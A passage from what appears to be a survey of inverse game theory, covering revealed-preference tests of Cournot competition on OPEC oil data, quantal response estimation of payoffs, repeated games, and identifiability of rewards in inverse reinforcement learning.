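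The paths to any two outcomes in the game tree split at a single point, where one player moves. If the observer deletes everything except these two paths, that player's choice reveals which outcome they prefer. When nobody is indifferent, these comparisons are enough to predict play in every reduced version of the tree. But for each pair of outcomes, the observer directly learns only one player's preference, and not how strong it is.

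*Observable implications of Nash and subgame-perfect behavior in extensive games* gives conditions that distinguish play fitting subgame-perfect equilibrium from play fitting only Nash equilibrium and play fitting neither. The observer must know the game tree to use these conditions, because an observer who could make up the tree could explain any choices as the result of players reasoning backwards from the end.

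### Testing oil producers

In the Cournot model, firms sell the same good and each chooses how much to produce. The price falls as total output rises, and each firm's payoff is its revenue minus its costs. Carvajal, Deb and colleagues (2013), in *Revealed Preference Tests of the Cournot Model*, ask whether a record of prices and outputs fits Cournot equilibrium if each firm's cost function stays the same while demand changes in any way. If costs can rise with output in any way, practically every record fits. The model becomes testable under the added assumption that marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, never falls as output rises.

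A firm in equilibrium produces up to the point where selling slightly more would add as much to its costs as to its revenue. Extra output earns the market price *P* but lowers the price on everything the firm already sells. This loss is the firm's output *Q*<sub>i</sub> times the steepness of demand, which is the same for every firm. If *c*<sub>i</sub> is firm *i*'s marginal cost, then

$$\frac{P-c_1}{Q_1}=\frac{P-c_2}{Q_2}=\cdots\ge 0.$$

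The observer can use this condition without knowing how steep demand is. Suppose that in one month the price is 10 and two firms produce 50 and 100. The larger firm's marginal cost can't be negative, so the ratio is at most 0.1 and the smaller firm's marginal cost is at least 10 − 5 = 5. In another month the price is 4 and the firms produce 60 and 110. The smaller firm produces more than before, so its marginal cost must still be at least 5, which is above the price of 4. No costs that satisfy the assumption can explain both months.

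When a record passes, the same reasoning puts bounds on costs. In an example with two firms and five observations, the final price is 20 and both firms are producing more than in any earlier observation, so neither firm's marginal cost can exceed 20 at any observed output. One observation earlier, the price is 22 and the firms produce 15 and 90. The price is then at least 2 above the smaller firm's marginal cost, so it must be at least 12 above that of the larger firm, which produces six times as much. The larger firm's marginal cost is therefore at most 10. Continuing in this way shows that both firms' marginal costs were at most 8 in the first observation, when the price was 28.

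Carvajal and colleagues applied the test to the monthly oil production of 12 members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, and seven other countries from January 1973 to April 2009. They tested small groups of countries over periods of three to twelve months, which limited the chance that costs had changed. The table shows how often the data contradicted the model.

| Countries and period | OPEC members | Other countries |
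|---|---|---|
| 2 countries, 3 months | 28% | 44% |
| 2 countries, 12 months | 90% | 96% |
| 3 countries, 6 months | 89% | 98% |
| 6 countries, 3 months | 89% | 99% |

The contradictions were at least as common outside OPEC, so they are not good evidence of a cartel. The test also assumes that the production figures are exact. A later version that allows for measurement error does not reject the Cournot model at the 5 per cent level.

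A pass also could not have shown that the countries were competing. Carvajal and colleagues note that any such record fits perfect collusion, because an observer who knows nothing about demand can always choose demand curves under which the total output would maximize a monopoly's profit. Their test can detect whether some firms have more market power than others, but not how much power they all have.

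Testing for equilibrium play is therefore different from recovering payoffs. If the test fails, the observer learns that the assumptions about behaviour, costs and data can't all be right, but gets no estimate of the payoffs. Passing the test gives bounds on the payoffs, which are valid only if the players behaved as the model assumes.

### Slightly different versions of one game

Carvajal and colleagues let demand change in ways the observer doesn't know. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* considers observers who know something about the changes. Each observation is a correlated equilibrium of a slightly different version of one underlying game, perhaps because the city or the road conditions differ. A candidate game is δ-consistent if some set of versions has the observed equilibria and lies within δ of the candidate, after subtracting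 any changes the observer knows about. The distance can be the largest difference in any single payoff or the sum of the squared differences. In both cases the consistent games form a convex set, and a computer can find its diameter efficiently.

Constant games still fit if the observer knows only that the changes were small, so variation alone doesn't shrink this set enough. Known changes rule these games out. Suppose a company enters a market when the licence costs 1 and stays out when it costs 3, with its rival absent both times. Its gain from entering, before subtracting the fee, is then between 1 and 3. If each payoff may also have shifted by up to δ for unknown reasons, the range becomes 1 − 2δ to 3 + 2δ. The fee gives payoffs a unit of measurement, as payments did at the bridge. But *W*, the part of a player's payoff that depends only on the others' actions, still cancels, so the set's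 diameter stays infinite unless the observer fixes some payoffs in advance, for example by setting the payoff from staying out to zero.

An observer who also learns each player's average payoff in each equilibrium can recover *W* as well. Such an observer might know the companies' quarterly revenues, or how long drivers spent in traffic. Each average gives one linear equation for the unknown payoffs. If there are as many linearly independent equilibria as there are outcomes, and no payoff shifts by more than δ, the game that requires the smallest shifts differs from the true one by at most

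$$2\,\lVert E^{-1}\rVert_\infty\,\delta.$$

Each row of the matrix *E* lists the probabilities of the outcomes in one equilibrium. If every equilibrium assigns probability 1 to a different outcome, the norm is 1 and the error is at most 2δ. If the equilibria are nearly alike, the norm is very large, so more observations help only if they differ enough from each other. For example, suppose a game has four outcomes and four equilibria, and each equilibrium gives a different outcome a probability of 0.26 and divides the rest equally among the other three. The uncertainty in the payoffs can then be dozens of times the size of the shifts.

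In a simulated Cournot market with ten firms, the diameter fell from about a third of the typical marginal cost with one observation to 3.5 per cent with ten and 0.7 per cent with 100. This is far more precise than Carvajal and colleagues could achieve, largely because the simulated observer knew the exact demand curve and that each firm's marginal cost was constant.

### Conditions that affect only one player

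Econometricians who study market entry often look for a variable that affects one player's payoff but not the others'. Studies of airlines often use the distance from a market to an airline's existing network. Kashaev and Salcedo (2019), in *Discerning Solution Concepts*, call such variables excluded covariates. They study games in which each firm either enters a market or stays out, and the firms have complete information about each other's payoffs but the observer lacks some of that information.

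A rival's distance is useful because it changes what the rival does without changing what any given outcome is worth to the airline. Suppose the airline enters 84 per cent of markets where its rival is so far away that it never enters, and 50 per cent of otherwise identical markets where the rival is so close that it always enters. If the factors the observer can't see have a standard normal distribution, entering is worth an average of 1 standard deviation of those factors without the rival and 0 with it. Competition therefore lowers the airline's average payoff from entering by 1 standard deviation. Varying the airline's own distance in the same way shows how much distance matters to it.

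This argument uses extreme cases in which the rival's decision is certain, so Kashaev and Salcedo assume that the covariates can take any value, however large or small, although real distances have limits. When players look ahead, changes in rivals' policies or in how actions affect the future can provide similar information about payoffs. An observer who takes part in the game can also create variation by changing their own strategy.

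Without variation in the choice situation, an observer can get both the payoffs and the behaviour wrong. Kashaev and Salcedo describe two firms that each profit from entering a market only if the benefit of being alone in it exceeds a random cost. The cost can be negative, and then the firm always enters. When either firm could profit alone but not alongside the other, exactly one enters in a Nash equilibrium without randomising, whereas cautious firms that fear the worst both stay out. These two kinds of behaviour can produce identical data.

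For example, suppose the costs are independent and standard normal, the firms are cautious, and being alone in a market is worth 0.84. Both firms enter in 25 per cent of markets, one enters in 62 per cent, and neither enters in 13 per cent. An observer who assumes Nash equilibrium can match these figures exactly by setting the value of being alone to 0.36. Now suppose the government offers one firm a subsidy of 0.44 for entering markets that the other firm stays out of. The observer predicts that the share of markets with neither firm will fall from 13 to about 8 per cent. It rises to 14 per cent, because the subsidy creates more cases in which each firm stays out in case the other enters.

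Excluded covariates can resolve this ambiguity. Kashaev and Salcedo assume that the unseen factors are normally distributed and that firms never take actions that repeated elimination of dominated actions would rule out. They also require that firms facing the same payoffs behave in the same way, whatever combination of distance and unseen factors produced those payoffs. Under these conditions, an observer can identify the payoffs from the data and tell whether the firms are playing a Nash equilibrium. If the firms might also be colluding or guarding against the worst case, the observer can still tell which they are doing, but can't recover all the payoffs. Without the requirement that equal payoffs lead to equal behaviour, even an observer who knew every payoff, as in a laboratory experiment, could be unable to tell whether the players were in equilibrium.

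## Reading payoffs from choice frequencies

If a driver always takes the better action, an observer can learn which action is better but not by how much, because the driver goes every time whether going is worth 1 more than yielding or 100 more. A driver who chooses with some noise goes more often when the gain is larger. An observer who knows what kind of noise affects the driver can therefore also learn something about the size of the gain from how often the driver goes.

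### From frequencies to payoff gaps

In the logit form of quantal response, a player whose expected payoff from action *a* is *U*(*a*) takes that action with probability

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\eta U(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\eta U(b)}},$$

where η is the precision parameter. At η = 0 the player chooses completely at random, and as η grows the player comes closer to always taking the best action. Dividing the probabilities of two actions removes the sum in the denominator, and taking logarithms then gives

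$$U(a)-U(b)=\frac{1}{\eta}\,\log\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}.$$

For Row's frequencies of 73 and 27 per cent, the logarithm is about 1, so the gap is about 1 if η = 1, as before, and about 0.5 if η = 2. The formula works for any number of actions. With η = 1, a poacher who hunts in three areas with frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 values the first about 0.7 more than the second and about 1.8 more than the third. A perfect optimiser would never visit the two worse areas, so the observer could not learn how those two compare.

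Payoffs are hard to estimate when the players' choices are either too noisy or not noisy enough. Suppose going is worth exactly 1 more than yielding, and an observer who knows η estimates this gap from 1,000 rounds.

| Precision η | How often the player takes the better action | Standard error of the estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.63 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.07 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 99.995% | Usually no finite estimate |

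At η = 0.1 the payoffs barely influence the choices, so small errors in the frequencies become large errors in the estimated payoff gap. At η = 10 the player has a 96 per cent chance of taking the better action in all 1,000 rounds. If that happens, every sufficiently large gap fits the record about equally well.

### Averages over the opponent's choices

In a game, a player's expected payoffs depend on how often the others take each action. In 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed quantal response equilibrium, in which every player responds noisily to how often the others actually take each action. The observer can then use the logit formula to infer the payoff gap between two actions, averaged over the opponent's mix of actions.

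Suppose the ranger patrols the north on 25 per cent of nights and the poacher hunts there on 60 per cent. As before, the poacher gains *d*<sub>1</sub> by choosing the north when the ranger is there, and *d*<sub>2</sub> when the ranger is in the south. With η = 1,

$$0.25\,d_1+0.75\,d_2=\log\frac{0.6}{0.4}\approx 0.41.$$

In a Nash equilibrium the right side would be zero, because a poacher who mixes must be indifferent. The 0.41 rules out the game in which nothing matters to the poacher, and it fixes the scale of the gaps. But this is still one equation in two unknowns. A genuine poacher with *d*<sub>1</sub> = −3 and *d*<sub>2</sub> = 1.54 satisfies it, and so does an informer with *d*<sub>1</sub> = 3 and *d*<sub>2</sub> = −0.46. If the ranger went north on half of all nights, the poacher would hunt there about 33 per cent of the time and the informer about 78 per cent. A leader facing a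 noisy follower can therefore learn a lot by changing strategy.

With noisy choices, a player with *n* actions supplies *n* − 1 equations, the same number as a player who mixes over all *n* actions in a Nash equilibrium. The advantage of noise is that every action enters an equation, whereas actions that a player never uses in a Nash equilibrium supply only inequalities.

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* works out when these equations are enough in a zero-sum game with known η. Each player maximises their expected payoff plus a bonus for unpredictability, equal to the entropy of their choice probabilities divided by η, which leads exactly to the logit formula. If one player has *m* actions and the other has *n*, their choices give *m* + *n* − 2 equations. The *mn* payoffs always outnumber these equations, so the observer also assumes that each payoff is a weighted sum of *d* known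 features. In a park with six areas, for example, ten equations are too few to find 36 separate payoffs but may be enough to find three weights, on the number of animals, the distance from the road and the risk of arrest.

For each area, the observer averages the features over the ranger's frequencies and subtracts the averages for a reference area. The weighted sum of these differences must equal the gap that the logit formula gives. The ranger's choices give more equations for the same weights, with the sign reversed. The data determine the weights uniquely if and only if the matrix of differences has rank *d*, meaning that *d* of the equations are independent. The rank is lower than *d* if a feature is the same in every outcome, or if two features always change in proportion, as when areas with more animals are also proportionally further from the road.

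If the rank condition holds, the observer can count how often the players take each action and solve the equations by least squares. After *N* rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sum of the squared errors in all the payoffs is at most a constant times

$$\frac{m^2+n^2+(m+n)\log(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

Halving the typical error therefore takes about four times as many rounds. The constant can be very large because it depends on the rarest action. An observer who sees an action ten times in 1,000 rounds knows the logarithm of its frequency only to within about 0.3, compared with 0.03 for an action the player takes half the time. Bergerault and colleagues point out that in the worst case, error bounds of this kind grow exponentially with the product of the precision and the size of the payoffs.

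In simulations where the rank condition held, with four actions for one player, six for the other and two features, the errors fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*N* as the number of rounds *N* rose from 1,000 to a million. Where the condition failed, with six actions each and six features, the estimated payoffs did not approach the true ones, although the equilibrium they implied approached the true equilibrium. Ten equations determine six weights only if six of the equations are independent, so counting equations is just a first check. Reproducing the equilibrium is also a weak test of the estimates, because the poacher's payoffs and the informer's would both reproduce it, even though the two would react in opposite ways to a new patrol schedule.

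When the rank condition fails, the observer can report all weight vectors of reasonable size that nearly satisfy the equations. The distance between the reported set and the true feasible set shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, but the feasible set does not shrink.

### When the form of the noise is unknown

The logit formula is a special case of a more general model, in which a random disturbance is added to each action's expected payoff before every choice and the player takes the action with the highest total. The disturbances could be mistakes in calculation or considerations the observer has left out. If they are independent draws from the extreme value distribution, the choice frequencies follow the logit formula. Researchers usually choose this distribution for convenience.

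Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that any choice frequencies that give every action some chance form a quantal response equilibrium of any game for some distribution of the disturbances. This holds even if the disturbances must average zero and be independent across actions. It also holds if every action's disturbance must have the same distribution, provided the disturbances can be correlated.

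Suppose yielding is better than going by 1 on average. Let the disturbance to going be 1.5 with probability 0.73 and about −4.06 with probability 0.27, and leave yielding undisturbed. The disturbance averages zero, and Row goes whenever it is positive, which happens in 73 per cent of rounds. An observer who applied the logit formula with η = 1 to these frequencies would conclude that going is better by 1. A smooth disturbance can mislead the observer in the same way.

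So if the observer knows no more than this about the noise, choice frequencies from a single game contain no information about the payoffs, not even about which action is better. Haile and colleagues argued that when quantal response equilibrium fits data from one game well, the fit is informative only to the extent that the assumptions about the noise are restrictive. They did not present their result as a criticism of the model itself.

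One response is to assume something weaker than logit. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) puts conditions directly on how players respond, requiring that they take better actions more often than worse ones and that an action become more likely if its expected payoff rises while the others stay the same. These conditions exclude the disturbances in the example. From frequencies of 73 and 27 per cent, an observer can then infer that going is better than yielding against Column's current behaviour, but the payoff gap could be any positive number.

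To learn more about the gap, the observer needs to see several games and to assume that the disturbances keep the same distribution when the payoffs change. The theory then makes testable predictions. For example, if a change in the game raises the expected payoff of only one action, players will not take that action less often. In *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019) tested a full set of such predictions in laboratory games of matching pennies, in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. They rejected quantal response equilibrium for the pooled data, but for more than half of the individual subjects they could not reject it.

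Pooling players' choices can mislead an observer even if every player follows the logit formula. Suppose half the players have η = 0.5 and half have η = 4. On average, they choose the better of two actions 80 per cent of the time if the payoff gap is 1, and 87 per cent of the time if it is 2. The logarithm of the pooled odds rises by only a third when the gap doubles, so an observer who treated the group as a single logit player would underestimate the change in the gap.

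Melo and colleagues assumed that subjects' payoffs were simply the money they earned. Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, dropped this assumption as well. They allowed each participant to value money in any way that rises with the amount, and the noise to have almost any distribution, as long as neither changes from game to game. They proved that sufficient variation in the money at stake identifies both. Changing only the opponent's stakes changes how the opponent plays, which changes how likely each of the participant's outcomes is but not what it is worth. The observer can therefore infer the shape of the noise from the participant's reactions, then use it to turn choice frequencies into payoff gaps, much as with the logit formula.

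In their own matching pennies experiment, Hoelzemann and colleagues rejected quantal response for 70 per cent of participants under the conventional assumptions, but for only 30 per cent under the flexible ones. They also strongly rejected the logit formula, finding that very small and very large disturbances were more common than it implies and moderate ones were rarer. Participants tended to choose the action at the top of the screen, and an observer using the logit formula would mistake that habit for a preference. If η = 1, a person who picks the top action 60 per cent of the time when both actions are equally good would appear to value it 0.41 more than the other.

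### Precision and stakes

Even an observer who knows the form of the noise may be unable to determine its size. The logit formula depends only on η multiplied by the payoffs, so a careful player with little at stake behaves exactly like a careless player with a lot at stake. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* considers the same zero-sum games as *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, but instead of assuming that the observer knows η, it assumes that the observer knows the length of the vector of weights, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares.

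The method first solves the equations as if η were 1, which gives the weights multiplied by the true η. It then rescales the result to the known length. Suppose there are two features and the first step gives 1.5 and −2, a vector of length 2.5. If the true length is 1, the weights are 0.6 and −0.8 and η is 2.5. If the true length is 5, the weights are 3 and −4 and η is 0.5. Both answers fit the data equally well. The solution is unique if the rank condition holds and the players don't take all their actions equally often. If they did, the first step would give weights of zero, which can't be rescaled to the known length.

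In simulations with ten actions per player, five features and 10,000 rounds, the blind method, which is not given η, had an average error of 0.12 in the weights. A standard method had an error of 0.14 when given the true η, 0.50 when it assumed twice the true value, and 1.04 when it assumed half. These results are weaker evidence for estimating η than they appear, because the blind method assumed the correct length for the weights, which was 1. Assuming twice the true η makes the weights half as long, an error of 0.5, and assuming half makes them twice as long, an error of 1, so nearly all of the standard method's extra error came from the scale. The blind method would make the same errors if it assumed a length of 0.5 or 2.

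An observer who assumes the wrong length can still recover the relative importance of the features. In a further simulation, assumed lengths from a tenth of the true value to ten times that value changed the estimate of η in inverse proportion, but the direction of the weights stayed accurate. This is enough to predict behaviour in similar games if the players' precision stays the same, but not to say how much a player cares. Few observers would know the length of a player's preference vector, but a payment can provide the missing unit. If offering Row one unit of money for yielding multiplies the odds of yielding by *e*<sup>2</sup>, while Column behaves as before, then η is 2 per unit of money.

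However, precision may not stay the same. Haile and colleagues note that researchers who fitted the logit model to experiments typically estimated a new precision for each version of a game. Some who tried to explain several versions with a single distribution of disturbances rejected it or found that it predicted poorly. The best-fitting distribution seemed to vary with the stakes and the players' experience. If people take more care when more is at stake, an observer who assumes constant precision will attribute the effect of that extra care to larger payoffs and overestimate the difference in stakes.

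### Preferences and decision rules

Precision is only one part of a player's decision rule, and an observer can confuse payoffs with other parts of the rule too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, with a focus on AI systems that might infer people's goals from their behaviour. They consider an observer who knows exactly what a single person would do in every situation, so more data cannot help. The observer tries to explain this behaviour using payoffs and a planner, a rule that turns payoffs into behaviour. Without restrictions on the planner, any payoffs fit, because one possible planner ignores the payoffs and always produces that behaviour.

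Scientists often deal with this kind of freedom by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and payoffs. Such a program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself, since applying the planner to the payoffs produces the behaviour. But some absurd explanations need only a description of the behaviour and a few extra instructions, so a preference for simplicity will not exclude them. In one, the person values nothing and simply behaves this way. In another, the person is perfectly rational and gets a payoff of 1 for doing whatever they do.

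An observer also cannot use simplicity to tell whether a person wants something or its opposite. If the observer reverses the sign of every payoff in an explanation, and replaces the planner with one that reverses the signs back before using them, the behaviour is the same and the program's length changes only slightly. Someone who seems to be a poacher skilfully avoiding the ranger could instead be an informer who wants to meet the ranger but always does the wrong thing. An assistant that adopted the reversed payoffs would work against the person it was meant to help.

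These results show that absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex. They argue that it would have to include many details about human biases, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that centuries of effort have not produced a simple method for separating goals from mistakes.

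The conjecture is open to doubt. If the shortest program for a person's behaviour computes how to achieve certain goals, those goals are part of the simplest description, and an observer could look for them there. An argument similar to the one for the conjecture would apply to physics, where a "law" that lists every event needs no initial conditions, yet physicists do separate laws from initial conditions. The comparison with physics is weaker if people have nothing in their heads resembling a fixed set of goals.

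The problem of reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, and observers have to solve it by assumption. Hoelzemann and colleagues assumed in their experiment that people prefer more money to less, which is about as modest as such an assumption can be. Participants who disliked money and reliably chose against their own wishes would have produced the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake. They hope that a few modest normative assumptions will let observers infer the rest from data.

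### Telling decision rules apart

Observers can also test decision rules against each other if they restrict the possibilities enough. The usual test is whether a rule could have produced the data. Kashaev and Salcedo use a stricter one, calling a rule discernible if no other behaviour they allow could have produced the same data. Nash equilibrium fails this test in their example of the cautious firms. It passes when the observer has data on excluded covariates such as distance, as does every other rule under which firms avoid actions that repeated elimination of dominated actions would rule out.

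After recovering the payoffs from markets with extreme distances, the observer must work out how the firms behave at every combination of costs, without seeing the costs in any market. How often firms enter at given distances is an average of their behaviour over a normal distribution of possible costs, and changing the distances shifts that distribution. Kashaev and Salcedo use a property of the normal distribution, called completeness, to show that two different patterns of behaviour cannot give the same average at every position of the distribution, though they might at one. The observer can then pick out the cases in which either firm could profit alone but not alongside the other, and check whether one firm enters or both stay out.

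This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because Kashaev and Salcedo allow far fewer decision rules. Their assumptions exclude a firm that always chooses against its own interests, since it would enter markets where it was certain to lose money. They also require equal payoffs to lead to equal behaviour, so the observer cannot explain an awkward pattern by supposing that the firms follow one rule in nearby markets and another in distant ones. Both assumptions are plausible for airlines, but less so for people with strong habits or firms that imitate their neighbours.

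Even when an observer can recognise that firms are colluding or cautious, some of their payoffs stay hidden because the firms' choices don't depend on them. Colluding firms maximise their combined profit, so if both enter a market, their choices depend on their total profit and not on how much each firm earns. If competition lowers profits, a firm that guards against the worst case considers only what it would earn if its rival also entered. The observer can tell from its choices that it is cautious, but can't learn what it would earn as a monopolist.

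## Players who care about the future

Firms can behave as though they were colluding even if each cares only about its own profit. When they expect to meet again, each may hold back from competing aggressively today because the other would retaliate tomorrow. An observer who ignores the firms' concern for the future will conclude that holding back is profitable in itself.

### Cooperation under a threat

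In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector, so in a single round both defect.

Now suppose the game goes on forever, and each player values a payoff in the next round at β times the same payoff now. This number β, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. It is close to 1 for patient players and lower for players who are impatient or think the game may stop. If both players cooperate until somebody defects and then defect forever, cooperating earns 3 in every round, while defecting earns 5 once and 1 in every later round. Neither player gains by defecting if

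$$\frac{3}{1-\beta}\ \ge\ 5+\frac{\beta}{1-\beta},\qquad\text{that is, if}\quad \beta\ge\tfrac12.$$

With a lower β, endless cooperation is impossible, because permanent defection is already the harshest punishment available.

Another pair of players might feel so guilty about defecting that the guilt would lower their payoff by 3. For them, cooperating is always best, however little they care about the future. Both pairs cooperate in every round, so their records are identical. If both pairs learned that the next round was the last, the first pair would defect, but the guilty pair would keep cooperating.

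The same problem arises in other repeated games. By the folk theorem, as stated in *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games* (2023), sufficiently patient players can reach in equilibrium any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player at least what it could secure on its own. Many patterns of play therefore fit the same payoffs, and an observer who sees one pattern could explain it with many different sets of payoffs. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, extended the argument from payoffs to behaviour, showing that subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out virtually nothing an observer could see over a finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game. A player who cooperates for 100 rounds with a constant defector may be expecting repayment later, or avoiding a punishment that the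 observer never sees.

The observer can still learn something if the future can only be worth so much. Abito and Chen (2021), in *How much can we identify from repeated games?*, consider a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays an unknown amount α between 0.5 and 2. A lone defector gets 2, a lone cooperator gets −1, and mutual defection pays 0. Suppose both players always cooperate and β is 1/2, so that all later rounds together count as much as the present one. Defecting would gain a player 2 − α immediately. The most it could cost is the gap between the best and worst future averages, which are 3α/(1 + α) and 0. Cooperation therefore requires

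$$2-\alpha\le\frac{3\alpha}{1+\alpha},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha\ge\sqrt3-1\approx 0.73.$$

Abito and Chen note that their bounds can be tightened. An observer who is sure the cooperation will continue can replace the best future average with α, which raises the lower bound to 1.

The observer can learn about players' patience from lopsided outcomes. A player who cooperates while the other defects accepts −1 now and can expect an average of less than 2 later, so β must be at least 1/3. In this example the observer uses only the fact that an outcome sometimes occurs, not how often, because the frequency may just reflect which of the many equilibria the players are in.

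Knowing the players' strategies would help much more. According to Abito and Chen, Lee and Stewart proved in 2016 that an observer can identify payoffs up to shifts and scale if the observer knows a player's best response to every strategy, or to one suitable strategy. But a strategy includes what the player would do after a defection, which the observer never learns if both players always cooperate.

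In the laboratory, researchers can ask subjects for their strategies, an approach that Romero and Rosokha (2023) distinguish from inferring strategies from actions. In *Strategy choice in the infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, Dal Bó and Frechette had subjects design strategies to play in their place, and found that designing them had a negligible effect on the subjects' behaviour. Some subjects chose permanent retaliation, and others chose tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last action.

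Inferences from actions depend heavily on which strategies the analyst considers. Using data from the same experimental treatment, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber estimated in 2012 that 55 per cent of subjects played tit-for-tat, while Breitmoser estimated in 2015 that 90 per cent used a single type of randomising strategy. *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data* reports an experiment in which subjects who tried to identify strategies from a record of play tended to infer punishment strategies when several kinds fitted equally well.

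### Present payoffs and future values

In a repeated game the players face the same choice every round, but in many other situations their actions change what they face next. In 1987, for example, John Rust modeled when the manager of a bus garage replaced engines. Models like his have a state *x*, such as the condition of the engine, and a transition law, which gives the probability of each next state *x*′ after each action.

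Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed in 1993 how to get from choice frequencies to the values behind them. For logit noise with a precision of 1, the logit formula applies as before, except that the value of an action now includes the future it leads to. Let *p*(*a*|*x*) be the probability of action *a* in state *x*, and let *V*(*x*) be the player's expected total payoff from that state onwards. Then

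$$u(x,a)=\log p(a\mid x)+V(x)-\beta\,E[V(x')\mid x,a].$$

With enough data, the observer can find the choice probabilities and the transition law by counting, but *V* is hidden. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, whatever values the observer chooses for *V*, the formula returns payoffs that would produce exactly the observed behaviour. With *n* states and *k* actions, there are *nk* unknown payoffs but only *n*(*k* − 1) independent frequencies, which leaves one free number for each state.

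If two choices of *V* differ by a function *h*, the resulting payoffs differ by

$$h(x)-\beta\,E[h(x')\mid x,a].$$

Adding this to a player's payoffs does not change the player's choices, because the additions cancel over time. Each round, the player gains *h* of the current state and loses β times the expected *h* of the next one, then gains that amount back in the next round. In total, the player gains *h* of the starting state, whatever it does.

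For example, suppose an engine is new for one month and then worn, and β is 0.9. The manager gets a benefit *g* in any month that starts with a new engine, and pays *c* to have a new one next month. Replacing the engine is worth 0.9*g* − *c*. The two managers in the table behave identically because this value is −1.1 for both. Setting *h* to 10 for a new engine and 0 for a worn one turns the first manager's payoffs into the second's, adding 10 to the benefit and 9 to the cost.

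| | Manager A | Manager B |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefit of a new engine, *g*** | 1 | 11 |
| **Cost of replacement, *c*** | 2 | 11 |
| **Value of replacing** | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| **With a subsidy of 2** | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **With longer-lasting engines** | −0.4 | 7 |

A subsidy affects both managers in the same way. But suppose a manufacturer introduces engines that have an even chance of still being new after each month of use. The discounted expected benefit of one replacement rises from 0.9*g* to about 1.64*g*. Manager B would now gain by replacing worn engines, but manager A still would not. An observer who knew only their past choices could predict the effect of the subsidy but not of the new engines.

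Rust and, in 2002, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed that an observer can remove this ambiguity if they know the discount factor, the distribution of the noise and the payoff of one reference action in every state. The observer can then solve for *V* and recover the other payoffs. They need to know the discount factor because a manager who ignored the future completely and faced a cost of 1.1 would also make the same choices.

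Researchers often set the payoff of the reference action to zero in every state. In a one-shot game this is harmless for predicting behaviour, but when players care about the future it is an assumption that could be false. If keeping an engine is worth zero whether it is new or worn, then *g* is 0 and *c* is 1.1. An observer who assumed this would predict behaviour correctly under the subsidy, but not with the longer-lasting engines if the garage belonged to manager B.

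Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found the same transformation in 1999 in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Engineers sometimes add "shaping" rewards for progress towards a goal. If the program loses as much by moving away as it gained by approaching, it gains nothing by going in circles, and its best behaviour stays the same. As Cao and colleagues explain, Ng and colleagues attached the extra reward to the state the program actually reaches, so it cancels under every transition law. The managers' payoffs depend only on the current state and action, so the difference between them cancels only under the law used to calculate it, and new engines can reveal it.

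### Seeing the same payoffs in different environments

Suppose a third manager has B's payoffs but a discount factor of 0.8. Replacing is worth 0.8 × 11 − 11 = −2.2 to this manager, compared with −1.1 to manager B. The difference of 1.1 must equal 0.1*g*, so *g* and *c* are both 11. Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors, or two sufficiently different transition laws, generally identify the payoffs up to an added constant. Each environment has its own unknown *V*, but the payoffs for every state and action must be the same in both, which usually gives more equations than unknowns.

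*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test that an observer can run before seeing any choices. The observer builds a matrix from the two transition laws and discount factors. The payoffs are identified up to a constant exactly when the matrix's rank is one less than twice the number of states. In 100 randomly generated environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. In the earlier *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the observer chooses the environments. Cao and colleagues note that this can identify payoffs that depend only on the state, up to shifts and scale.

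These results assume that the players in both environments have the same payoffs and that the observer knows their discount factors. If the observer believed the third manager's discount factor was 0.7, they would divide 1.1 by 0.2 and conclude that *g* was 5.5, half its true value. Even with the right discount factors, dividing by 0.1 multiplies any error in the difference between the managers' estimated values by ten. Skalse and Abate point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that a simple model can hardly capture the full relationship between people's preferences and their behaviour.

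An observer cannot learn some payoffs, however many environments they see. Suppose the manager dislikes rain. The manager cannot affect the weather, so this dislike never influences a choice. Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state evolves independently of the player's actions and the rest of the state, the observer cannot identify the payoffs from any number of environments, even up to a constant. The dislike of rain is a single player's version of *W*, the part of a payoff in a one-shot game that depends only on what the others do.

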